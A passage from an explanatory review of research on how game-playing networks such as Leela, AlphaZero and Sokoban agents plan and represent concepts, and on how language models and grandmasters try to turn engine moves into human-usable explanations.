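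Steering may have solved some of the 71.7% without restoring an earlier solution. Most winning moves in these puzzles are aggressive, so any push towards aggression should help. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved, where there was no earlier solution to restore. It solved 519 extra puzzles in total and lost 129 that the network had previously solved. The experiment shows that caution strongly influences the output, but Sandmann and colleagues have not described the mechanism that produces it.

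The researchers ruled out one other explanation, that training had taught the network the wrong answer. The policy output learns from MCTS, and when they ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. The network probably has a tendency to play safe that helps in ordinary games but carries over to positions where it is a mistake.

Lin and colleagues found a similar case in the newer network. White could checkmate with the queen in one move, but the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. When they switched off a feature that detects a player's own pawn, on a square unrelated to the mate, the probability of the checkmate rose to 90.6%. They traced the low probability to the network giving too much weight to defence. This is one position, chosen for close study, so it does not show how common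 the fault is.

### Why "it looked ahead" can be a false explanation

Suppose someone runs the look-ahead tests on a forgotten puzzle and finds that the future moves are present, that they affect the probabilities, and that a probe can read them. The look-ahead supported the sacrifice, but the network played a different move. Each test result is real, but the explanation "The network looked ahead and chose the best line" would be wrong about the decision.

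Saying that the network rejected the sacrifice because it had found a better continuation would also be inaccurate. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, Leela's value output gives a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network selected. A more accurate account would be: "An intermediate layer ranked the sacrifice first, drawing on information about later moves. The last layers shifted towards safer moves, and the network selected one."

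The explanation changes again if Leela plays with its search switched on. With enough search, the full program usually finds the moves that its network drops. An explanation of the network alone would then describe an error that the full program corrected.

The same problem affects solved puzzles, though less visibly. Finding look-ahead in a network doesn't establish that the look-ahead decided the move, because the heuristics may have favoured the same move. An explainer should check whether removing the look-ahead changes the selected move, not just its probability. Sandmann and colleagues ran such a test on forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead was detectable and the correct move ranked first in the second-to-last layer. Cutting the single connection displaced the correct move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles. In the rest, other connections or other kinds of computation were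 enough to keep it first.

### A plan written on the board

Researchers have a much more complete description of networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes through a maze onto targets. The agent cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The networks in these studies run the same three layers three times before each move. Researchers rewarded them for success during training but gave them no planning procedure or built-in model of what each move does.

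In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count a network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained probes to predict which way the agent would next push a box off each square. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

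The routes grew step by step, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once. In some levels, an obvious but impossible route appeared first, and a longer one that worked then replaced it. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour became steadily more accurate, as expected if extra time improves the plan.

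Bush and colleagues tested the third condition by changing the agent's plan. They built levels with a short and a long route, and altered the activations to favour the long one. The agent took the long route itself in 90–99% of cases, depending on the layer, and pushed a box along the long route in 56–81%. When they used directions from untrained probes instead, the success rates were about 30% for the agent's own route and 4–32% for the box's.

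Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further and read much of the procedure directly from a network's weights. The network stores its working information in 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square of the board. The procedure goes roughly as follows:

1. **Representation.** In 59 of the channels, which the researchers call path channels, a high number marks part of a route. In a "box right" channel, for example, it means that a box on that square will move right.
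2. **Starting points.** The network first marks squares next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
3. **Extension.** Small sets of weights extend each marked route one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. They continue straight ahead more strongly than they turn.
4. **Correction.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same weights carry these back along a route and erase it, which leaves room for another.
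5. **Selection.** If two routes send a box in different directions from the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one remains.

Erasing the stored contents of the path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing the same number of randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. When the researchers disabled the selection step in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. They found the same main mechanisms in four other networks they had trained separately.

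This description can answer questions that a probe cannot. The network usually chooses short routes because their two ends meet sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues found no number in the network that measures a route's length. If someone asks why the network pushed a box down instead of right when both routes were equally good, the answer may be that the weights for "down" are slightly larger. That is a faithful contrastive explanation, although it doesn't give the kind of reason people expect.

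Taufeeque and colleagues also compared their channels with earlier probes. Edits to the channels for the agent's own movement changed its next action as intended in 53.2% of cases, while edits based on probes succeeded in 20.7%. The probes had given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. An explanation based on the probes alone would have included some channels that contributed nothing.

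### Rhymes chosen in advance

Writing a couplet raises a simple version of the same question, because language models produce text one word or part of a word at a time. The model might pick a rhyme before it begins the second line, which *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) calls planning, or only when it reaches the end, which the paper calls improvisation. Under the paper's definition, planning requires an internal representation of a later word that is active early and influences the words leading up to it.

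*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, presents evidence that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes in advance, though the researchers had expected it to improvise. They gave the model a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and its second line ended with "rabbit". The researchers found activity for "rabbit", among other possible rhymes, before the model wrote any of that second line. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, the line ended in "green" and still made sense, though it no longer rhymed. Because the rest of the line changed to suit the new ending, the early activity was guiding the words that led up to it.

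Anthropic's evidence is a few examples from one closed model. In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues tested 23 open models by steering them towards a different rhyme at the end of the first line, and the models generally switched to it. In another test, the researchers removed the first line and the final word of the second, then had the models complete the second line. All the models supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in that line had already made the ending likely. The researchers conclude that even small models plan in this way.

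Steering at the last word of the first line, though, may change only the sound that the model later has to match. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) therefore examines the line break, the last point before the second line begins. In the largest model of each of three families, probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activations there. But patching those activations changed the rhyme only in Google's Gemma-3-27B, where it succeeded up to 63% of the time. The other two models made almost no use of the information at the line break and relied on the first line's last word throughout.

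This is the clearest example of what a probe can miss. From the probe results alone, someone could have explained all three models the same way and been wrong about two of them. Even for Gemma and Claude, the evidence that the model had a rhyme ready before it began the line is much stronger than the evidence that it searched for the best line. Nobody has shown that either model compared complete versions of the line.

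### Search or many heuristics?

These networks may instead mostly combine heuristics, some of which happen to concern future moves. This is plausible because networks of this type tend to add up the results of many short computations, and researchers have found collections of heuristics behind arithmetic in language models. Leela could have learned that a certain arrangement of knight, pawn and rook usually favours a sacrifice. The rook's destination would be part of that pattern, so patching it would have a large effect even if the network never computed what happens there. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

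The two readings predict different results in some tests:

| Test | If the network searches | If it matches stored patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Change a distant consequence but keep the familiar pattern | The first move changes when it should | The first move stays the same |
| Use unfamiliar layouts or slightly different rules | It still finds good moves | Its play gets much worse |
| Allow more computing steps | Its answers improve | Its answers change little |
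| Make the best line fail | The line with the next-best outcome takes over | The replacement depends on surface features |

No single test is decisive, because a rich enough set of patterns could pass any one of them. The most informative experiment would combine the first two. Researchers would take positions unlike those in training, change only the outcome of one line several moves ahead, and check whether the network's first choice changes accordingly. They would also have to show that the new outcome affected the choice through the network's representation of that outcome.

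The Sokoban networks do well by these standards. They improve with extra time, and the weights that extend routes work the same way anywhere on the board. After Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened those weights by a factor of 1.4, a network trained on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level. Stored patterns for whole positions are unlikely to explain that result. "Search" is a fair description, although the network spreads numbers across a grid instead of listing possible futures one by one.

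The evidence supports look-ahead by Leela in many difficult positions but doesn't settle whether it searches. The corruptions in Jenner and colleagues' experiment resemble the first test in the table, since they changed details that the weaker network mostly missed. Cruz suggests trying chess with altered rules, which would be a good version of the second test. The third test can't be used on the network alone, because it processes every position with the same 15 layers.

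The two readings can also both be partly right. A network can use heuristics to pick a few promising moves, look ahead along those, and then use other heuristics to decide the result. In the forgotten puzzles, the network uses both lookahead and heuristics, and they lead to different answers.

### Why the answer depends on the position

Jenner and colleagues did not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. Many positions have an obvious move, such as recapturing a piece, and look-ahead would add little. Sandmann and colleagues found that in some positions every layer gave a high probability to the final choice, while in many others the ranking of moves changed completely in the last few layers.

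The mechanism varies even among difficult puzzles. Cruz sorted these puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures on the first move's square and the third move goes elsewhere. When all three moves land on different squares, none of the heads has a strong effect. That layer 12 head is also more active in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer seems to contribute more in longer lines that do not.

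An average over 22,000 puzzles cannot explain a particular move, so anyone explaining one needs to run the tests on that position. The logit lens can show at which layer the move became the network's top choice, and patching can show whether its continuation affected that choice. An ablation can show whether the network would still have chosen the move without that information. If nobody has run these tests, the explainer can accurately say only that the network often uses look-ahead in positions of this kind.

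### What remains unexplained

No study gives a reliable figure for how much of a network's computation it has explained, and different measures would give different answers. The Sokoban work is probably the most complete, but even there Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the 96 channels, and they call their account partial.

The account of Leela has much larger gaps. Jenner and colleagues found that 78 of the 360 heads follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook, but these heads probably have many other functions as well. Jenner and colleagues do not describe precisely how look-ahead works. The connection in layer 12 is the best-understood part, and it has a large effect in only a minority of puzzles.

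Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the computation in Claude, even for short prompts, and that some of what it shows may come from the tools instead of the model. For a prompt of a few dozen words, it took a few hours of human work to understand the result. A model that writes thousands of words before it answers would take far more work.

Naming a feature can also suggest that people understand it better than they do. Lin and colleagues wrote rules to describe selected features and checked how often each rule held. Their rule for a feature that detects checkmate threats by the enemy queen fitted only 67% of its activations, partly because the check counts weak activity as an error. They could not describe some other features at all. The possible causes they list include errors in their method, real opacity in the network, and the possibility that people may not yet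 understand the board well enough to recognise what the features detect.

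## Teaching people the ideas behind an engine's moves

Some of what researchers find inside a chess network may correspond to ideas that no player has had yet. Explaining such an idea in familiar terms would misdescribe it. A listener who lacks the concept cannot follow an accurate explanation, but people can learn new concepts. Chess and Go players have good reason to try, because programs, called engines, now beat every human, and anyone can look up the moves an engine prefers.

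### A move that experts did not expect

In March 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board and try to surround territory. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, farther in than professionals normally play at that stage. The move surprised Lee and the commentators. AlphaGo won that game, and the match by 4–1.

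AlphaGo's search chose a move even though the program had calculated only a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) cite move 37 as an example of knowledge that only a machine had. They also point out that a program can outplay people through sheer computing power, new combinations of known ideas, or ideas that people lack. The surprise of move 37 does not show which of these produced it. If AlphaGo relied on an idea, a person might learn that idea and use it elsewhere, but if it found the move only by calculating further than any person can, there is little to teach except the moves that follow.

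### Human ideas in a program that never saw a human game

AlphaZero learned only from self-play, so it might not have developed any human concepts. To check, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained probes for such concepts at every layer of the network and at many points in its training. They took some concepts from Stockfish's evaluation, such as king safety and mobility, and wrote 116 more themselves, such as whether a player still has both bishops.

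The probes could recover many of these concepts, at least in part, so chess players already have names for much of what AlphaZero learned. Accuracy often stayed low until about 32,000 training steps. After that, it rose quickly over the network's first ten or so layers and levelled off in later ones. When the researchers predicted AlphaZero's value output from piece counts alone, they got roughly the relative piece values that beginners learn.

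As AlphaZero became stronger, though, its activations matched Stockfish's score for threats less well. The probes could detect Stockfish's "imbalance" score in early layers but not in the last layer before the network divides into its policy and value outputs. McGrath and colleagues also searched the activations for recurring patterns without human labels, and could not explain most of those they found in the later layers.

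### Extracting an idea that has no name

Schut and colleagues looked for new ideas in those later layers. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, and represent it as a vector, a list of weights on the network's activations. Their method has six steps:

1. Collect positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, one slightly stronger than the other, prefer different moves. This favours ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training.
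2. Run the search on each position. Pair the line of play that AlphaZero prefers with a line that the search rated clearly worse or visited much less.
3. Find a vector that scores the preferred line higher than the rejected one at every step.
4. Keep the vector only if a weaker network can learn from positions that illustrate it.
5. Keep it only if it fits AlphaZero's games better than it fits human games.
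6. Find further positions where the vector separates the preferred line from a rejected one, and use these as puzzles.

The third step is a convex optimisation problem, a type that computers can solve reliably because any solution that cannot be improved by small changes is the best overall. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ those after t moves of the rejected line. The program looks for the vector v that solves

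minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t.

‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and minimising it sets most of them to zero. A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as printed, so in practice the program presumably requires a margin. If an idea concerns something to avoid, the inequality reverses.

Suppose a layer held only three numbers, which were (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) after one move of the preferred line and (0.1, 0.2, 0.6) after one move of the rejected line. The vector (1, 0, 0) gives the lines scores of 0.9 and 0.1, so it separates them using just one of the three numbers. The main layer the researchers studied holds 16,384 numbers, but a few short lines of play supply only a few dozen conditions. Many vectors could satisfy those conditions, and most probably mean nothing in other positions.

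The fourth step is meant to remove these meaningless vectors. The researchers used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student, one that agreed with the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained the same student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. This step removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

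In the fifth step, the researchers tried to rebuild each vector from patterns of activation in AlphaZero's games, and then from patterns in grandmasters' games. They rejected 27.1% of the remaining concepts because AlphaZero's games did not consistently give the closer match. At these rates, 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters. But this test measures novelty by the positions that arise in human games, so it may count an idea as new when grandmasters already know it but their opponents rarely allow it.

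### Four grandmasters

The four people who tried to learn the concepts were among the world's strongest players. The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but neither version shows which player achieved which results.

Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them or told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

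| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

(The preprint gives the last grandmaster's final score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16.)

All four players improved, but they gained only 11 puzzles in total, and one player accounts for five of them. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The journal version reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because eight rises, three ties and two falls that add up to 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain may well be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper suggests.

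The design also leaves other explanations open. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, but with only four per concept in each test, the later ones could well have been easier by chance. The grandmasters may also have learned something more general, such as to distrust the natural move when a puzzle comes from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they argue that players at this level already look for unusual moves. A second group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before taking the same final test would have helped test these explanations, but the researchers made this comparison only for the student network.

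Using AlphaZero's move as the standard also means that a grandmaster could lose a point for understanding a position in a way that suits human chess. In one drawn position, AlphaZero chose a pawn move that forced the draw at once. A grandmaster objected that other moves also kept the draw while giving a human opponent chances to go wrong, and called AlphaZero's choice "practically definitely a wrong move". AlphaZero's training gave it no reason to prefer a difficult draw to an easy one. According to the preprint, grandmasters in the final test also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose another, which counted as wrong.

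### One idea learned and one missed

One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for one concept before studying it, and two of four afterwards. In an early puzzle, this player wanted to develop a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, inviting Black to chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn's advance has weakened Black's king position. In one line, this lets White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, whereas White would be losing if the pawn were still on h7.

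In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn advance in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using small tactical threats to improve one's own pieces and restrict the opponent's. They admit that it may not be clear exactly what the examples have in common. In the final test, the grandmaster found a bishop move that forces an enemy rook into a passive position before White starts to play on the other side of the board. This move seems to fit the description, but so would many other good moves.

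Another concept involved giving up material for space and active pieces. In one early puzzle, the grandmaster who studied it found AlphaZero's first move and, after seeing the rest of the plan, commented, "Seems convincing to me." In a later puzzle, AlphaZero advanced a pawn on the edge of the board to weaken Black's pawns. The grandmaster considered this but rejected it because Black could reply with a rook move aimed at keeping the extra material. AlphaZero evaluated the rook as badly placed there. The researchers conclude that the grandmaster did not learn this concept. One missed puzzle is weak evidence for that, but it shows that someone can find a plan convincing and still not choose a similar one when the solution is hidden.

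### When human concepts fade in deeper layers

Teaching may be much harder if the strongest networks move away from human concepts altogether. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) argue that this happens in a network that plays at grandmaster level without any search, and they describe its deeper layers as increasingly "alien". They trained probes to detect six concepts, including control of the centre, at four of the network's 18 layers. For well-defined concepts, accuracy was around 80–85% in the early layers and typically 50–65% by layer 15. Guessing would score 50% if half the positions contained the concept.

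Lower probe accuracy does not establish that the network has replaced a human concept with something foreign to people. The network may instead have kept the information in a form that the probes cannot read, or discarded it after using it, as someone who has added up a bill no longer needs the separate prices. McGrath and colleagues favour a similar reading of the imbalance score, which disappears from AlphaZero's later layers and seems to play little direct part in its evaluation.

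The probes themselves seem to have had difficulty. Lomasov and colleagues also tried a more flexible probe that reads the activations for the whole position. With enough examples, it should detect anything the simpler probes can, yet it scored lower on every concept. The test suite that supplied the ordinary chess positions has only 100 per theme, which is very few for training such a probe. A shortage of examples would lower scores most where the encoding is hardest to read, which could be in the deeper layers.

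Schut and colleagues used the same test suite on AlphaZero and got a different result. Their vectors for human themes still ranked about 90–92% of new comparisons correctly in the network's last layers. The network and the measure both differ from those of Lomasov and colleagues, so this doesn't refute their finding, but it suggests that human concepts can stay readable in the deeper layers of a strong program.

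Lomasov and colleagues also tested their probes on Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. For knight outposts, which are secure advanced squares, accuracy fell from 84% to 72%. They take such drops as evidence that the network memorises familiar patterns instead of understanding concepts. But they had trained these probes on ordinary chess, so the probes may have picked up features that accompany a concept only after ordinary openings. Training new probes on Chess960 didn't solve the problem, but the researchers had only 40 positions per concept to work with.

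A better test would be to steer the deeper layers by strengthening or weakening a concept in them. If the network's moves change accordingly, the network still uses the concept, even if the encoding is unfamiliar.

### Did professional Go players learn ideas or copy moves?

Professional Go provides evidence on a much larger scale. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used the engine KataGo to rate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They compared the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after KataGo's best move. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then improved substantially after AlphaGo's victory. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game.

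Engines probably caused much of this improvement. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of research on elite players, describes a study of South Korean professionals who had no access to an engine during military service. They did not improve significantly, while professionals with access did. The review also cites an estimate that the quality of decisions rose by about two percentage points in less than two years, with larger gains for younger players. These results show that engines helped, but not whether players understood the moves they adopted.

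Shin and colleagues considered whether players had only memorised engine moves. Move quality improved even among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's first choice. It also improved in moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games no longer matched any earlier recorded sequence by move 21. Players also got better at answering an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred move, when a memorised sequence would no longer apply.

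This is good evidence against memorisation of whole games, but players can also memorise smaller patterns, and a new board position may still contain a familiar corner. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, studied corner patterns, defined as the first eight alternating moves in one quarter of the board. The four most common patterns made up 8–13% of those played before engines became available and as much as 37% afterwards. The most popular pattern of the engine era had almost never appeared before, and soon reached 18.7%. Four memorised corners could cover 32 moves, so copying could explain some of the improvement that Shin and colleagues found after move 20. A player may also copy an engine's second choice, or the first choice of another engine.

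The top tenth of players adopted the new patterns more than the bottom tenth did. Choi and colleagues argue that engines do not explain their moves, so it takes a strong player to work out why a pattern is good and how to continue. That is plausible, but the difference might also arise because the best players spend more time preparing with engines. Fanatical Futurist's *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* (2026), a repost of an *MIT Technology Review* feature, reports that players train to replicate AI moves as closely as they can, even when they don't understand the reasoning.

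*How Go players disempower themselves to AI*, an essay by a Go teacher, argues that players have memorised engines' moves without understanding them. In the teacher's analysis, players improved only before move 60, where they can reproduce what they have memorised, and not later, when they have to think for themselves. Shin and colleagues examined only the first 60 moves of each game, so their data cannot show whether players improved later. One reader of the essay suggests instead that engines have produced the most knowledge humans can use in the opening. Later moves also depend more on calculating exact sequences, so someone could understand an engine's opening ideas and still play the rest of the game no better.

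The teacher also offers anecdotal evidence that is relevant to anyone who asks people whether an explanation helped. Many students at the teacher's online school secretly consulted engines during practice games. Those who later talked about it said they had stayed in control and were still thinking for themselves and improving. The teacher believes that people in this position greatly underestimate how lost they would be without the engine.

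Game records probably cannot show whether a player understood a move or copied it, because the move looks the same either way. A direct test could use two positions that differ by one stone, with the engine's usual move right in one and wrong in the other. A player who had only memorised the move would tend to play it in both. Schut and colleagues could add similar pairs to their chess puzzles, for example with a position in which provoking the pawn to h6 gains nothing.

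### From the idea back to the move

A player who has learned one of AlphaZero's ideas may be able to justify some of its moves and predict more of them without knowing how the program chose a particular move. Schut and colleagues fitted the vector for each idea to lines of play that the search had already ranked, so the vector describes a difference between those lines, but that difference may not have caused the ranking.

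Steering the network away from an idea and repeating the search would show whether the idea influenced the move. The preprint reports a related experiment with human themes from the test suite. Strengthening a theme's vector could help AlphaZero's network solve more of that theme's puzzles, especially if the vector represented the theme accurately. This is evidence that the network can use such themes, but the experiment did not cover the new ideas the grandmasters studied.

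Sometimes the accurate explanation of a move is a calculation. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved its queen to a corner and kept the queens on the board, although Black seemed to have a dangerous attack. The grandmaster said that Black's threat would have been a real worry, but that AlphaZero had a tactical answer that was "quite hard to spot". Without that answer, the queen move might have been a mistake. An explainer should show the answer, because a general lesson about active queens would leave it out.

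A preference may also be an accident of training. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points and compared the resulting networks in the Ruy Lopez opening. Black has two main replies, a knight move and a pawn move, which many experts consider equally good. Two of the networks gave the knight move a probability of around 90%, and the other two gave the pawn move a nearly equal probability. A teacher could justify the knight move by explaining the ideas behind it, but those ideas wouldn't explain why one network preferred it to the pawn move, since the same training method also produced networks with the opposite preference.

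## Putting an engine's strategy into words

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas had to learn them from positions and moves alone, though most players want the ideas described in words. A language model can write a description for any move an engine prefers, but its wrong explanations read as smoothly as its correct ones. In 2026, several research groups therefore looked for ways to tell useful explanations from ones that only sound plausible.

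### What the language model has to work with

The simplest design gives a language model the engine's moves and has it put them into words. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, call this task strategy verbalization, which means describing an engine's strategy so that a player can carry it out. Starting from a chess puzzle, they use Stockfish to find the best move, keep only the opponent's three best replies, and add Stockfish's answer to each. The language model then summarises this small tree of moves.

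Such a summary can accurately describe what Stockfish recommends and the play it predicts, but not how it chose the first move, because the tree is built from separate queries about each position rather than from the record of one search.

A few moves and scores also leave out most of what a chess network has computed. In *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026) therefore connected a language model directly to Leela's network. Their system, LLAMIA, converts activations from one of Leela's last layers into 32 inputs that the language model reads alongside ordinary text. LLAMIA can also try a hypothetical move and read the activations for the resulting position. The researchers trained a second version that received only text, typically Leela's top moves with their probabilities and values.

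LLAMIA scored 0.75 on an automatic measure of game commentary, and the text-only version scored 0.40. When the researchers shuffled the 32 inputs, LLAMIA's performance fell towards the text-only level, so its output does depend on Leela's internal state. The commentary still may not describe that state accurately, because training rewarded commentary that scored well, whether or not it matched what the activations represent. The text-only version also received little information, and a fuller summary, such as a tree of replies, might have narrowed the gap.

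Other systems choose the move as well as explaining it. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, introduce QUEEN, which joins a Leela network to a small language model. It writes an analysis followed by a best move, an expected line of play and an evaluation. Its training went as follows:

1. The connection between the two networks learned to answer questions about the board, such as which pieces attack a square after a given sequence of moves.
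2. The model imitated about 8,400 analyses by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.
3. In seven further rounds, the model analysed a position and then the positions after its three most promising moves. Another language model merged those three analyses into a new explanation of the first position. QUEEN trained on the new explanation unless its line of play was illegal or worse than the old one according to Stockfish.

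QUEEN's estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697 over those seven rounds, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 on Lichess. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol 2071. Each estimate comes from only 32 games. On 1,000 ordinary positions, 97.1% of QUEEN's first moves avoided a mistake, defined as a loss of at least ten percentage points in the expected chance of winning. 66.6% of its complete lines avoided one, a higher share than the other models managed. A language-model judge gave its use of chess concepts 2.76 out of 5, against 3.61 for GPT-5.6 Sol. QUEEN plays much better than the model whose analyses it first imitated, but seems to describe chess ideas less well.

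Because QUEEN chooses its own moves, its text could in principle describe how it chose them. Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether it instead copies Leela's choice and adds reasons afterwards. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, QUEEN chose the same move as Leela in 46.2%. This is good evidence against simple copying, but QUEEN could still make its own choice and then add unrelated reasons. The training did little to prevent this. The researchers used Stockfish to filter the examples by their moves and replaced the numerical evaluations with Stockfish's, but neither step tested whether the stated reasons led to the move.

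LoGos is a similar system for Go. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) discusses a move that people would usually explain as cutting Black's stones apart. LoGos's explanation was instead that the move stopped Black's attack and gave White a solid base, which isn't exactly wrong but misses the main point. Its reinforcement learning gave no reward for using Go terms correctly.

### Checking the words against the board

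An explanation should at least describe the position correctly. *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Oh and colleagues, 2026) splits chess commentary into separate claims, which a language model checks with chess software. For example, to check the claim that the queen attacks a bishop, the model can use the software to list the squares the queen attacks.

One study tested six language models on 325 chess moves. Without chess software, GPT-5.4 got 22.0% of its checkable claims wrong, and the smallest model got 55.5% wrong. Access to Stockfish and other tools lowered GPT-5.4's error rate to 9.2%. It also greatly improved the model's ability to recognise bad moves, which had been very poor. Newer models may do better without tools.

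A language model that grades commentary without checking the board can miss such errors. One grader gave 4.9 out of 5 to a comment in which two of the three main claims were false. Hebbar and colleagues found 451 comments in which at least half the claims were false, and this grader rated a third of them highly relevant. Their own checker isn't fully reliable either. In a sample of 50 claims, experienced players agreed with 83–94% of its "incorrect" verdicts but only 14–57% of its "correct" ones, so the true share of false claims may be higher.

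An accurate comment can still leave out important points. The best systems covered only about 58% of the points that expert annotators made. The accuracy score also excludes purely strategic claims that software cannot check, which are often the reasons a player most wants to hear.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *GameCommBench*, try to check strategic reasoning by breaking an analysis into statements and the logical links between them. A language model then judges whether the state of the game supports each one. Six models averaged 0.246 across five games, including chess and Go, while human commentary scored 0.78. On the board games, longer reasoning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0.206 to 0.532. Zheng and colleagues call this measure "faithfulness", but it compares the text with the game, not with any program's computation.

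An explanation can match a model's preference and still be false about the board. Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026), in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, gave LoGos further training and tested it on "atari", a threat to capture stones on the next turn. They made 1,000 pairs of Go positions that differed by one stone, so that the same move was atari in one position but not in the other. The model labelled the move correctly in both positions in only 14.6% of pairs. In positions where the move was bad and not atari, the model usually rated it about the same as a much better move. When it showed a clear preference, it favoured the bad move 90.8% of the time if it had called the move atari, and 50.0% of the time if it hadn't. The study doesn't show that the false label caused the preference, but "I like this move because it is atari" would have sounded consistent with the model's choices.

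### Giving the description to a player

Cui and colleagues test a description by what a reader can do with it. The reader plays the puzzle with the description in view, and Stockfish evaluates the final position. The score is

1 / (1 + e^(−0.368a)),

where a is the reader's advantage in pawns. A level position scores 0.5, and a three-pawn advantage scores about 0.75. At each of the opponent's turns, the test tries Stockfish's three best replies and continues with whichever one the reader handles worst. A description that covers only the expected line will therefore do badly.

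On 100 puzzles, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.622 without help and 0.813 with descriptions it had written from the engine's tree. Descriptions based only on themes such as "fork" or "king safety", which don't identify the move to play, raised its score only to 0.648.

Thirty university students then tried 30 puzzles from a children's chess book, where the best possible score was 0.722:

| Help | Three replies tested | Main line only |
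|---|---|---|
| None | 0.437 | 0.452 |
| The book's solution | 0.531 | 0.573 |
| Generated description | 0.513 | 0.604 |

Both kinds of description helped. The differences between them are too small, compared with the spread among players, to show which is better. With three replies tested, o3 gained more from the generated descriptions, while the students gained slightly more from the book's. Researchers who use a language model as a stand-in for human readers could therefore choose the description that helps people less.

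This test measures whether people can follow a description, not whether they learn anything they could use in their next game. A description can also do well on the test without giving reasons, since o3 got its highest score, 0.851, with the engine's bare tree of moves.

### Trying the idea on new positions

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, ask whether the idea in an explanation still works elsewhere. They call such an idea a motif, for example "the player to move is ahead in material", and express it as a short program that returns yes or no for any position.

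They took 100 positions from master games and had Stockfish play out several continuations of the best move and of a weaker alternative. A language model saw four positions from each group and proposed motifs to tell them apart. The researchers then tried each motif on 24 new positions in three groups:

- eight that follow the best move and keep its advantage
- eight that follow the weaker move
- eight "nearby negatives", which follow the best move but lose the advantage through a later error.

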